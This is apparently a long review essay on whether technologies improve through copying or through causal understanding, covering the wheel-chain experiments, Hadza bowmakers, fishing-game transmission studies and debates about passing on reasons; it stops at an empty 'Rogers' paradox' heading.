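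People can work out how to make simple things without being taught. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets and found that teaching helped but was not essential. They attribute this to causal reasoning, which lets a person work out from a discarded tool and the remains of a meal how somebody made the tool and why. They think such inferences are much less plausible when it is hard to tell from an object how it was made.

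The Polar Inuit's failure to rebuild their lost kayaks after the epidemic shows the limits of reconstruction. Once visitors had shown them how, they kept to the visitors' design for decades, which looks like copying. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that the survivors knew too little about boats to reinvent the kayak, but enough to learn from experts. This explains how quickly they recovered the kayak, but it also means they needed the experts.

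Acerbi and Mesoudi regard preserving and reconstructing as two ends of a scale. Parents usually choose an existing baby name and keep it unchanged, while storytellers rebuild stories as they retell them. Where a given practice falls on the scale is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the level of detail examined, since a story's plot can stay the same while its sentences vary.

### Refining a tool and finding a new principle

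Understanding may also matter more for some improvements than for others. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes refining a technology from incorporating a new natural phenomenon into it. A natural phenomenon is any reliable effect that people can use, such as a hard edge cutting softer material.

Chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the ends of branches. They could get better at biting, but teeth crush and dampen the fibres, so there is a limit to how sharp a bitten spear can be. A stone flake would remove that limit, because it cuts the fibres and leaves them dry and stiff. Spear makers could then refine their cutting until they reached a new limit, which they could pass by hardening the point with fire. Refining any technique eventually reaches a limit, so a technology can keep improving only by making use of new phenomena.

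Refinement seems to need little understanding. Over the centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to f-shaped slots, which made the air inside resonate twice as efficiently. The rate of change fits a simple process in which makers copied imperfectly and people kept the more powerful instruments, though Derex does not rule out deliberate experiment.

New phenomena can also turn up by luck, as when capuchin monkeys pound stones and produce sharp flakes without meaning to. But many phenomena bring no reward when someone first notices them. A bent branch springs back, and this doesn't help a hunter until he combines the branch with a string and a projectile. Somebody has to see that the springiness might be useful, and then spend time on trials that may fail. Derex thinks this probably requires causal reasoning and an ability to pursue distant goals. Learners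 likewise have little reason to copy a step with no visible benefit unless they can see its purpose.

Derex argues that understanding opens up new technologies, but nobody has yet tested this as people have tested refinement. Most existing experiments, including Derex's own wheel experiment, ask people to refine something within fixed limits, where he expects understanding to matter least. Osiurak's paper aeroplane chains have the same limitation, so they cannot show that understanding opens up new technologies either.

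### What each side now grants

In a commentary on Osiurak and Reynaud, Derex and Boyd write that they never denied that reasoning plays a role in cumulative culture. They argue that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. They also question what the experiments measure. The physics student who follows Einstein has already learned physics from other people, so the comparison may reflect earlier social learning rather than a talent for reasoning. And even if an Inuk could work out alone how to build a kayak, survival also requires warm clothing and harpoons, and nobody has time to work out all of them.

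Osiurak and Reynaud accept the point about time, agreeing that solitary reasoners would have to start from scratch in each generation and would never accumulate anything. But they do not accept that seeing a demonstration is enough, and they cite an experiment in which children had to make a hook from a pipe cleaner to reach something. Alone, 8 percent of four- and five-year-olds and 30 percent of six- and seven-year-olds succeeded. After a demonstration, 79 and 67 percent did. Osiurak and Reynaud emphasise the children who still failed, though they may have failed through clumsiness or inattention. The rise from 8 to 79 percent among the younger children is just as good evidence that a demonstration is enough.

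In another commentary, Moll, Nichols and Pueschel (2020) object that human technical reasoning makes no sense apart from our social way of life. They showed 21 adults an olive pitter, and only one worked out what it was for. Osiurak and Reynaud answer that most people would succeed if they also had an olive. That seems likely, but in saying so they concede that people often need others to tell them a tool's purpose before they can reason about how it works.

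Osiurak and Reynaud also admit that New Caledonian crows are a problem for their account. The crows show signs of cumulatively improving their tools, apparently without the full technical reasoning that the account requires.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports similar concessions about the wheel experiment. Morin praised the experiment but said that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". Derex and his colleagues agreed that intelligence plays some part and that the two explanations probably lie on a continuum. Boyd still thought the evidence favoured culture.

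## Do tools improve without understanding?

In an experiment in Lille, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi asked students to make a wheel roll faster. The students worked in chains, each starting from the previous student's settings. At every step the researchers measured the wheel's speed and how well the student understood the wheel. If people can improve a tool just by keeping the changes that work, speed should rise along the chain while understanding stays flat. If improvement depends on reasoning about causes, the two should rise together.

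The Lille team published its results in 2019. Researchers in Lyon and Gothenburg then rebuilt the wheel and disputed what the results meant. A Toulouse team that includes Derex has since run a simulated version of the experiment with 900 people.

### Four weights on a wheel

The wheel has four spokes at right angles and rolls on a thin axle down a pair of sloping rails about a metre long. Each spoke carries a weight of about 100 grams that can sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 settings. A student picks a position for each weight on a computer. An experimenter then moves the weights and releases the wheel, and the screen shows how fast it went.

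The speed depends partly on the wheel's *moment of inertia*, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the axle. Moving a weight from the innermost position, 6.5 centimetres out, to the outermost, about 37 centimetres out, multiplies its contribution by about 33. As the wheel rolls down, the height it loses turns into forward motion and spin. For a balanced wheel of mass m, with moment of inertia I and axle radius a, the speed v after a drop of height h is given by

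v² = 2gh / (1 + I/(ma²))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the axle is thin, a² is tiny and nearly all the energy goes into spin. A student who pulls the weights in towards the axle therefore gets a much faster wheel.

The speed also depends on the *centre of mass*, the wheel's balance point, and some lopsided wheels never roll down. If the top and right-hand weights sit farther out than the other two, the balance point moves up and towards the downhill side, and the wheel gets a better start. But moving a weight farther out also adds inertia, so students have to trade one effect against the other. One very good solution is to keep all the weights close in except the top one, which sits a little farther out.

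Seventy students formed 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. The researchers paid students for their own wheels and for the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good ones. The researchers then tested understanding by showing each student ten pairs of wheels and asking which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

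The wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour on the first generation's last try and 145.7 by the fifth generation. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so four generations had closed roughly seven tenths of the gap. Test scores barely changed, averaging 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. The estimated change per generation was −0.04 of a point (95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.25), so understanding might have risen by a point over the whole chain but probably not by more.

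The students had some useful intuitions, since most of their wheels either balanced at the centre or had their centre of mass in the upper right, where it helps. The Lille researchers accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement, but they could not tell whether they came from an inborn feel for physics, everyday experience or school. A background in physics or engineering made no difference to the test scores. Rachel Kendal of Durham University, quoted in Scientific American, noted that even students of those subjects did not find the task intuitive.

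### Measuring what the builders know

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recalls that he and Reynaud admired the Lille paper's design and saw that its result contradicted the article they were writing. A couple of weeks later they noticed a problem with the test, in which "no difference" was never the right answer.

A student who guesses evenly among the three answers gets 3.3 out of 10 on average. A student who rules out "no difference", which is always wrong, and guesses between the other two gets 5. The Lille average of about 4.5 is therefore better than guessing if students took "no difference" seriously and worse than guessing if they didn't. The extra option might also have lowered scores in every generation and so hidden a modest rise.

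Osiurak's team built their own wheel, with a steel axle instead of a wooden one, and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also gave the tests to a control group that had never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

The rise in understanding did not necessarily cause the rise in speed. Better wheels may just as easily produce better understanding, because a student late in the chain starts with two fast wheels and can learn from them what fast wheels look like. People in Lyon who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better. Boyd's side and Osiurak's had now each run an experiment that supported its own view.

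The Gothenburg researchers had no stake in either account. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains of five people under three conditions. In the first, participants passed on their last two settings and a written theory, as some of the Lille students had. In the second, they also had to explain their reasoning aloud twice while they worked. In the third, they passed on their two best settings instead of their last two, because people normally try to learn from the best. The researchers also dropped the "no difference" answer.

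Speeds rose in all three groups, by about 0.87 metres an hour per try, and neither talking aloud nor passing on the best wheels made a clear difference. With only six chains per condition, a small effect would have been easy to miss.

The results on understanding depended on how the researchers measured it. Scores on the ten pairs of wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. The researchers also graded each written theory from 0 to 4. Those grades rose by about 0.4 of a point per generation over the first four generations, and people with higher grades tended to build faster wheels. But people who wrote better theories did no better on the ten pairs. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was flawed, because people practise building wheels but are then asked to compare drawings of them.

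That criticism seems fair, but the theory grades are also an imperfect measure of understanding. The rise in grades leaves out the fifth generation, whose theories got worse, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. Every chain in Gothenburg also passed on its theories, so anyone who reworded a good theory they had received would get a good grade, whether or not they could have worked it out themselves or could use it on a different wheel.

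Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that the wheel task records only behaviour, so we can learn little from it about the thinking behind that behaviour. A student may reach a fast setting by reasoning about inertia, or by adjusting an inherited setting slightly and keeping whatever works, and the wheel will roll just as fast either way. Many of their participants did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

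### What an inherited theory does

The Lille researchers ran another 14 chains in which students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 a theory about the centre of mass, 6 a theory that covered both, and 18 something irrelevant. Wheel speed improved about as much as in the chains without theories.

In the chains where students could explain things to each other, understanding improved relative to the other chains by about 0.4 of a point per generation, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.81. These chains started lower, so they ended only slightly ahead, and the researchers did not count this as substantial support for the idea that theories help. Still, this is the only sign in the Lille data that understanding can accumulate.

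The theories had a clearer effect on what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle built compact, balanced wheels. Their answers about inertia improved, but their answers about the centre of mass got worse, probably because a person who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. Students with a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse. Students without any theory who happened to build only balanced wheels gained the same one-sided knowledge as the first group.

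In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested how long a theory can survive. They gave each of 200 students either one sentence written by an earlier student or nothing. One sentence gave the full explanation, one mentioned only inertia, and one mentioned only the centre of mass. The fourth claimed that the wheel goes faster when the horizontal weights are closer to the axle than the vertical ones, which identifies neither inertia nor the centre of mass, the two things that matter. Students saw their sentence only briefly. They then had five tries with exact feedback, chose a final wheel for triple pay, and wrote down their own theory.

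| Theory | Wrote it at the end after receiving no theory | Wrote it at the end after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0% | 45% |
| Inertia only | 43% | 63% |
| Centre of mass only | 18% | 45% |
| Misleading | 0% | 30% |

None of the 40 students who worked alone found the full explanation. Nearly half of those who read it could state it afterwards, and 47 percent built a final wheel that fitted it. This is good evidence that people can inherit a causal model, at least a small one, that they would not have found alone in the time available.

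The misleading theory survived in much the same way, although its readers could see how fast their wheel had gone after every try. They tried as many different settings as anyone else, nearly five in five tries, but most of those settings fit the theory. A student who believed it could pull all four weights in, keep the vertical ones slightly farther out, and watch the wheel speed up. They would have no way to learn from this that the difference between vertical and horizontal didn't matter. Derex and colleagues compare this with early aircraft engines, whose turbine blades were attached in a place that let too much heat into the disc. Engineers took almost a decade to move the attachment point, and until then they had to use heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel.

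With five tries each, students who had received the full explanation built better final wheels than the control group, who had received none. Students who had read only about inertia, the more forgiving variable, beat the control group by about the same amount. Those who had read only the centre-of-mass theory did no better than the control group, because they often pushed it to extremes and produced wheels that could not complete a turn.

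### Taking the causes away

Researchers in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg tried to measure understanding and see whether it rose with speed. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, instead varied what there was to understand. They recruited 450 people online and put them into chains of five, with 30 chains in each of three conditions. Each person had five tries at setting four controls with 12 positions, could see the previous person's last two settings, and earned up to 40 pence a try.

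In one condition, people saw a simulated wheel roll down a track. In another, they saw only four sliders and a payoff. Nobody mentioned a wheel, but each setting had the same payoff as it would have had on the wheel, so people could still learn how some sliders affected the payoff. In the last condition, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings. Each setting's payoff stayed the same within a chain, but people couldn't use it to predict the payoff of any other setting. They could improve only by happening on a good setting and passing it on.

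Payoffs rose along the chains in all three conditions. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with 450 new people and a different task, and payoffs rose again. The table gives the average gain per generation, in pence.

| | Shuffled payoffs | Sliders that follow the wheel | Visible wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Second experiment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

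The left-hand column is the strongest evidence in the series that improvement does not require understanding. A critic could say that the Lille students knew more than the test revealed, but that objection doesn't apply to the shuffled condition, where there was nothing to know.

In the first experiment, people whose payoffs followed the real wheel earned about 11 pence more per try than people with shuffled payoffs. But much of this advantage may have come from a preference for symmetry that people had before they learned anything, rather than from reasoning. First-generation participants in every condition favored settings with opposite sliders at equal distances. Only 144 of the 20,736 settings are balanced in this way, but they always roll on the real wheel, and they paid 22.6 pence on average. Unbalanced settings rolled only 32 percent of the time and paid 8.4 pence.

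The researchers designed the second experiment to remove this advantage. They made the right-hand weight twice as heavy and asked for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. Tidy settings no longer paid unusually well, and the benefit of a causal structure fell to about 4 pence (interval 1.8 to 6.0).

Seeing the wheel had no measurable benefit in either experiment, with estimated differences of 1.1 pence and 0.4 pence and both intervals including zero. People who knew it was a wheel did start with better ideas. In the first experiment, their initial settings tended to put the centre of mass in the upper right, which speeds the wheel up, and in the second, in the upper left, which slows it down. By the fifth generation, people with plain sliders had found the same regions without knowing what the sliders stood for.

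This fits poorly with Osiurak's account, which gives reasoning about physical objects a special role. Heyes asked whether technical reasoning is a separate process or ordinary reasoning applied to tools, and on this task ordinary reasoning was enough. Osiurak could reply that watching a wheel on a screen is a poor substitute for handling one.

Saral and colleagues also report that the benefit of reasoning shrank as the solutions got better. In the second experiment, the chains with a causal structure gained an advantage during the first three generations and then levelled off. To slow the wheel, people had to move the weights outwards and shift mass to the uphill side. Knowing this roughly helped beginners a lot, because it ruled out most of the bad settings. But the slowest wheels that still roll are close to wheels that don't roll at all and pay nothing. People who knew only that more weight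 uphill slows the wheel could not tell how much was too much, so the idea that led them to good settings also led them to wheels that didn't roll. In the first experiment, wheels similar to the best ones also rolled, and the advantage lasted.

The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for a shrinking benefit is weak. In the second experiment, the researchers estimated that the advantage of having a causal structure changed by 0.05 pence per generation, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.66, which gives no sign of a steady decline. The claim is based on the shape of the curves, which the researchers examined after they had the results.

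The 4 pence gap between the two conditions may also overstate what reasoning contributed, because it includes whatever people gained by trial and error. Over much of its range, the wheel has a smooth slope like the one Fisher's argument assumed, and shuffling the payoffs destroys it. People can climb a smooth slope without knowing what a slider does by moving it one notch at a time, keeping changes that raise the payoff and undoing those that lower it.

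### Asking bowmakers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer working with an unfamiliar device. The Hadza of northern Tanzania make bows from local materials and depend on them for most of their meat. More than 95 percent of the men own a bow, and boys as young as three start making their own by imitating their elders.

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Robert Boyd, studied what bowmakers know about their bows. The researchers interviewed 64 skilled men aged 15 to 77 in five camps, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*. They asked the men how a small change to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the shot's noise, and compared the answers with experiments and engineering research.

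One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back. A stronger bow stores more energy and shoots the arrow faster. Another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow at rest, whose effects are less obvious. A greater brace height shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, which tends to slow the arrow, but it also tends to make the bow quieter, and a hunter may care about both.

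The bowmakers understood only some of the mechanical trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and there was no sign that a few experts held most of the knowledge. Harris, Boyd and Wood conclude that a complex tool can evolve with only partial causal understanding.

The interviews have the advantage of testing lifelong bow makers, but they may underestimate how much these men understand. Osiurak and Reynaud hold that people usually find technical principles hard to put into words. A man may feel with his hands that a limb is too stiff and know what to shave off, yet give the wrong answer when asked about brace height in the abstract. The lack of a trend with age is also weaker evidence than it looks. The youngest man in the study was 15 and had probably been making bows for a decade, so he may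 already have done most of his learning.

The interviews also don't show what the inventors knew. Somebody may have worked out centuries ago why a certain length or curve was best, and later makers may have copied the shape without learning the reason. In that case, the design would still have come from reasoning. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without *complete* causal understanding, which Pinker could accept with little change to his view. Harris himself says that the two hypotheses are not necessarily incompatible, and that some key features of Hadza bows and arrows are more likely than others to be associated with causal knowledge.

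### From a wheel to a bow

The wheel experiments may not demonstrate cumulative culture. A chain of five people has 25 tries in total, and no single participant in Lille, Gothenburg or Toulouse was given that many. One student with 25 tries might have matched the chain. The experiments therefore show that improvements can pass from person to person without much understanding, but they can't show that a chain achieves more than one person could alone.

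The chains lack some of the ways real communities keep good designs. Each person learns from a single predecessor and can't seek out a better one. If that predecessor had two unlucky final tries, the chain loses progress, and people often began with wheels slower than the ones they had inherited. In a real community, other people would still have the good design. Saral and colleagues think this is why the gains between generations were sometimes small. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of this kind of research, reports that improvement is more likely in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

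In other ways the task makes it too easy to improve without understanding. Participants start with a finished wheel, can change only the positions of its four weights, and get an exact speed from every trial. A bowmaker gets much noisier feedback, since an arrow may miss because of the wind or the archer, and he also has to decide what to vary. Students in Lille could not make the axle thicker, for example, which by the formula above would have sped the wheel up. The task therefore tests refinement and not the search for new principles, as Saral and colleagues acknowledge.

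The tasks also stayed the same from the first person in a chain to the last. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, a reply to work like the Lille experiment, argues that causal knowledge proves useful when circumstances change, such as when the usual material runs out or an old tool has to do a new job. The Toulouse researchers came close to testing this when they doubled one weight and asked for slow wheels instead of fast ones, but they gave the new task to new people. A test would have to change the wheel in the middle of a chain and compare people who had inherited only the settings with people who had also inherited the reason for them.

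## What is passed on: instructions, goals or explanations

The wheel stayed the same throughout each chain, so an inherited setting never went out of date. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) let the environment change between generations and recorded what people passed on.

### Which bait, or which fish?

The researchers recruited 1,093 people online and divided them into 12 "microcultures" of six generations, with about 15 people in each generation. Everyone played a fishing game for 12 turns, choosing a bait on each turn and seeing which fish it caught. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90 percent of the time and another kind 10 percent of the time. Some fish were worth more than others, and their worth never changed. In six microcultures, each bait's usual catch also stayed the same. In the other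 six, it switched to the bait's other fish with every new generation.

Players read a message before they fished and could edit it afterwards for the next generation. The first generation read messages from the researchers, which recommended either the best bait or the best fish. Later players inherited a message from somebody in the previous generation. The researchers were more likely to pass on messages from players who had been better at picking the right bait.

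The players had no way to plan for a changing world. They saw a market price for each catch, but the prices told them nothing useful about which bait was best. They also did not know that the baits could change or that successful players' messages spread more. If the messages in the two worlds came to differ, it was because some messages survived better than others. By the last generation they differed a good deal:

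| Share of final messages that mentioned | Stable world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| A bait | 95.5% | 79.8% |
| A fish | 23.6% | 78.7% |

In the stable world, people mostly handed down a procedure. In the changing world, they usually also said which fish to aim for.

The researchers had expected bait to drop out of the messages in the changing world, but it mostly didn't. On rereading the messages, they found that 68.0 percent of the ones that mentioned bait there used it to describe cause and effect. One player wrote that Zigu, a bait, "seems to consistently catch Addish fish in my experience". This information was sincere and useful, but it was out of date by the time anyone else read it. Each player lived through only one state of the world, so nobody could see that it changed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar limit in chains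 of AI agents that leave each other short notes, which tend to lose any rule that takes several attempts to notice.

Only the stable microcultures clearly got better at fishing. Their odds of choosing the right bait rose by an estimated 8.5 percent per generation (95 percent interval 0.7 to 17). In the changing world the estimate was 3.3 percent (−3.4 to 10.4). The intervals overlap a lot, so the experiment is weak evidence that stable cultures improve faster. Because the researchers had planted good advice at the start, the improvement probably came from good advice spreading, with little new discovery. The evidence about the messages is stronger, although the researchers thought of counting causal statements only after seeing the results.

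### When is an instruction worth following?

The figures below are for a simpler version of the game, invented to make the trade-off easier to calculate. They do not come from the experiment.

Suppose there are two baits and two kinds of fish, and only the silver fish is worth catching. One bait catches the silver fish 90 percent of the time and the other fish 10 percent of the time. The second bait has the reverse odds. Between generations, the baits either keep these odds or swap them.

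A learner who inherits the instruction "use the red bait" and follows it blindly catches a silver fish 90 percent of the time if nothing has changed, and 10 percent of the time if the baits have swapped.

Another learner inherits only the goal, "catch silver fish". She picks a bait at random, keeps it if it catches a silver fish, and otherwise switches. On her first turn she has a 0.5 chance of a silver fish. After that she has the right bait nine times out of ten, so her chance on each later turn is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Over 12 turns she averages (0.5 + 11 × 0.82) / 12, or about 79 percent. Her average is the same if the baits have swapped, because she didn't rely on advice about them.

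If p is the chance that nothing has changed, the instruction succeeds 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of the time. This exceeds 79 percent only when p is above about 87 percent.

The threshold depends on how many turns a learner has and how well they use what they learn from each one. If a life had only three turns, the goal-seeker would average 71 percent, and the instruction would be better whenever the chance of no change exceeded 77 percent. A learner who remembered every catch and always used the bait with the best record would average 85 percent over 12 turns, and the threshold would rise to about 93 percent.

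A third learner inherits the goal and the instruction, and treats the bait as a first guess to check:

| What the learner inherits | Baits unchanged | Baits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The bait, followed blindly | 90% | 10% |
| The goal | 79% | 79% |
| The goal, with the bait as a first guess | 83% | 76% |

Out-of-date advice about bait sets this learner back by only three percentage points, which may be one reason so many bait messages survived in the experiment's changing world. Old advice does very little harm to people who know their goal and check the advice, though it can badly mislead those who follow it blindly.

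### Copying actions and copying goals

Roberts-Gaal and colleagues link the two kinds of message to two kinds of learning from reward. A *model-free* learner records how much reward each action has brought and repeats the best one. A *model-based* learner records what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses both to work out the best action. Model-free learning takes little effort, but the learner has to start again when the world changes, whereas a model-based learner can reuse whatever part of the model is still true.

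In *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023) had earlier simulated a population in which some individuals copied other people's actions, some copied their goals, and some worked everything out alone. Copying a goal took more effort than copying an action, because the learner had to work out how to reach it. From time to time, a shock randomly reassigned which action led to which outcome. As shocks became more common, the action-copiers almost died out, but the goal-copiers survived as long as copying a goal took less effort than learning alone.

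Goal-copying can fail in two ways. First, a learner may copy someone who has ended up with the wrong outcome. If a teacher copied an outdated action and now catches worthless fish, a pupil who takes that catch as the goal will learn to catch worthless fish effectively. Second, outcomes may change in value, which the simulation did not allow. If silver fish became poisonous, people who had inherited the goal of catching them would adapt to each change of bait and keep catching poisonous fish.

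What a learner ends up knowing also depends on how the learner uses a copied action. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners who searched a small maze for rewards, first alongside an expert and then alone. Some learners tended to move towards the expert without trying to guess what the expert knew or wanted. Model-free learners of this kind did well until the expert left, when their performance collapsed to below that of model-free learners who had never had an expert.

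Model-based learners who followed the expert in the same way kept improving after the expert left. Their final model of the maze was closer to the expert's than the one solitary model-based learners built. Following the expert had taken them to the useful parts of the maze, where they could learn the layout for themselves. This fits Osiurak and Reynaud's view that learners rebuild understanding from what they copy. Model-free learners also did well alone if they instead gave extra value to the moves they saw the expert make. The walls never moved, so the simulation does not show whether the rebuilt model would help if the maze changed.

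### What people choose to say

People who know what a learner will face adjust their advice. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists. For each tourist, a guide could name a mushroom to pick or say how good or bad a feature was, such as being blue. The guide could see the first patch the tourist would visit, and knew how many unseen patches would follow. If the tourist makes H choices in all, the value of a piece of advice is

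(1/H) × (expected reward in the visible patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in an unseen patch)

When H is 1, only the visible patch matters, so it is ideal to name the best mushroom there. As H grows, the unseen patches matter more. "Take the spotted red one" is no help in a patch that has none, but knowing that blue mushrooms are bad helps everywhere. The guides mostly named a mushroom when the tourist had one patch to visit and mostly described features when there were two or four. Like the fish messages, these descriptions convey what is valuable but not why.

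The guides chose from a menu, but people who can write whatever they like mix explanations with instructions. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 80 people, in ten chains, played video games that were new to nearly all of them. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote advice for the next player. Most sentences described how the game worked or what to do, in about equal numbers, and both kinds predicted how far the next player would get.

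Explanations can also mislead. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) found that 88 percent of players' messages about similar games described how the game worked, and 11 percent of messages contained mistakes. One player read a false warning that the green blocks were dangerous and avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. This is a single case, but it resembles what happened to the students who inherited a misleading theory of the wheel.

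### Does it help to give reasons?

In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, Cathal O'Madagain and Michael Tomasello argue that human culture began to improve much faster once people handed down the reasons for their techniques. They expect three benefits from this and illustrate each with an imagined example.

1. Reasons help people choose between techniques. Suppose people on a shore tie up their canoes in different ways. One owner explains that her knot holds against the tide but comes undone with a single tug, while the others can only say that theirs is easy. A newcomer can choose her knot without waiting for a storm, which might sweep away the badly tied canoes.
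2. Reasons help people adapt a technique. A toolmaker wraps sinew around an arrow just below the stone tip. It looks as though the sinew holds the tip on, but its main job is to stop the shaft from splitting. An apprentice who has run out of sinew and guessed wrongly might use a copper ring, and the shaft would split on impact. An apprentice who knew the reason would use something that strengthens the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.
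3. People can improve the reasons too. One generation believes that arrows with hawk feathers fly well because hawks are fast. Somebody later realises that what matters is the spiral shape the feathers take on the shaft, and that people can twist turkey feathers, which are easier to find, into the same shape.

The first benefit requires people to tell good reasons from bad ones, and they often can't. Mrs. C in Los Molinas rejected a true account of microbes, and some of the wheel students held on to a false theory. The people who thought hawk feathers worked because hawks are fast presumably found that reason convincing.

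The second benefit, helping people adapt, depends on the reason describing something that stays the same while the practice has to change. O'Madagain and Tomasello borrow an example from Plato, in which a traveller knows that the road to Larissa goes north. If he loses the road, he can still head north, because Larissa has not moved. In the changing fishing world, people passed on which bait caught which fish, but those pairings changed. The reason also has to be accurate enough. Some women on Yasawa seem to have inferred a taboo on freshwater eels, which are harmless, from one on moray eels.

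Other evidence suggests that people do not easily adapt a technique they have only seen. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* describes an experiment in which children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook for one task and straighten a bent one into a rod for another. Seeing how to make the tool for one task did not help them with the other. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

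*Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* compares people who inherited a finished solution with people who inherited a rule of thumb. Those with the rule of thumb went on to produce more varied solutions. Variety gives a culture more solutions to select from, although many of them may be worse.

O'Madagain and Tomasello also say that reasons make a practice more stable. But they accept that people can keep copying successfully without reasons as long as conditions stay the same. The stable fishing world supports this, since its players kept recommending a bait for six generations, mostly without mentioning a fish. The case for reasons is therefore strongest when conditions have changed.

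### What a learner has to see

Learners can sometimes work out a technique from the finished object, without instruction or explanation. In the basket experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton gave 190 people string, newspaper, tape, drinking straws and other materials, and five minutes to make a basket that could carry as much rice as possible. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. The rest formed chains of six, with ten chains for each of three ways of learning. In some chains, people could inspect earlier baskets and learned how much rice each had carried. In others, they watched earlier people at work. In the remaining chains, they could not watch but could talk to people who had already made and tested a basket.

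The baskets carried more rice as the experiment went on, and the four groups improved by similar amounts. But the baskets differed in how well they held together:

| How people learned | Baskets that broke, after the first in each set |
|---|---|
| Alone, by trial and error | 15 of 50 |
| From finished baskets | 14 of 50 |
| By watching | 10 of 50 |
| By talking to earlier makers | 1 of 50 |

Zwirner and Thornton suggest that teachers could talk about weaknesses that a maker discovers only by using a basket. They do not report what the teachers said, so the benefit of teaching may have come from instructions, such as "use more tape", or from explanations of why a basket had failed. The task was also easy enough for people to do well alone, so it cannot show how people pass on a design that nobody could invent alone.

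Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, looked for a design that their learners would not invent. They adapted a task in which adults build towers from spaghetti, and asked 73 children aged four and five to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. Some children first watched an experimenter build a tower on a three-legged base, others saw only the finished tower, and the rest saw nothing. The children's towers averaged 17.84 cm for those who saw nothing, 28.62 cm for those who saw only the finished tower, and 28.07 cm for those who watched it being built. Watching the tower being built therefore gave no measurable advantage over seeing only the finished tower.

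No child invented the three-legged tower unaided. Only four copied it, three after watching the whole process and one after seeing just the result. A handful built smaller or taller versions. One boy looked at the model and said, "Oh, this is good, but I will make something else." Several children put too little plasticine at the bottom and too much higher up, so they had not grasped the physics. They could still get a useful idea from the model and build higher without understanding all of it.

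People learn less from inspecting a finished object when it hides how it was made. Reindl and colleagues say people can copy paper aeroplanes and baskets from a finished example, but seem to need to watch the maker to copy stone tools and virtual fishing nets. In one experiment with a weight-bearing device made of clay and reeds, designs improved when people could watch the makers but not when they could only inspect the results. This may not be a fair comparison with the baskets. Zwirner and Thornton point out that the people who inspected the clay devices did not know how well each had worked, whereas the basket makers did.

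Even watching may not be enough to learn to make stone tools. Zwirner and Thornton describe an experiment in which chains of beginners learned to strike stone flakes, starting from an expert. Beginners did better when a teacher could talk to them, but not when they could only watch or inspect the flakes. Skill still declined from one learner to the next when teachers could talk, but more slowly.

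## How much individual testing a culture needs

Inherited advice can go out of date, as the fishing players' messages about bait did, so somebody has to test it again. But testing takes more effort than copying, so each person does better by leaving the testing to others.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers (not the Rogers who described the boiling campaign in Los Molinas) showed that culture need not have made humans better off on average, even if natural selection gave them the capacity for it. Many people had assumed that it must have. Rogers made his argument using an imaginary animal, the snerdwump.

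### Rogers' paradox

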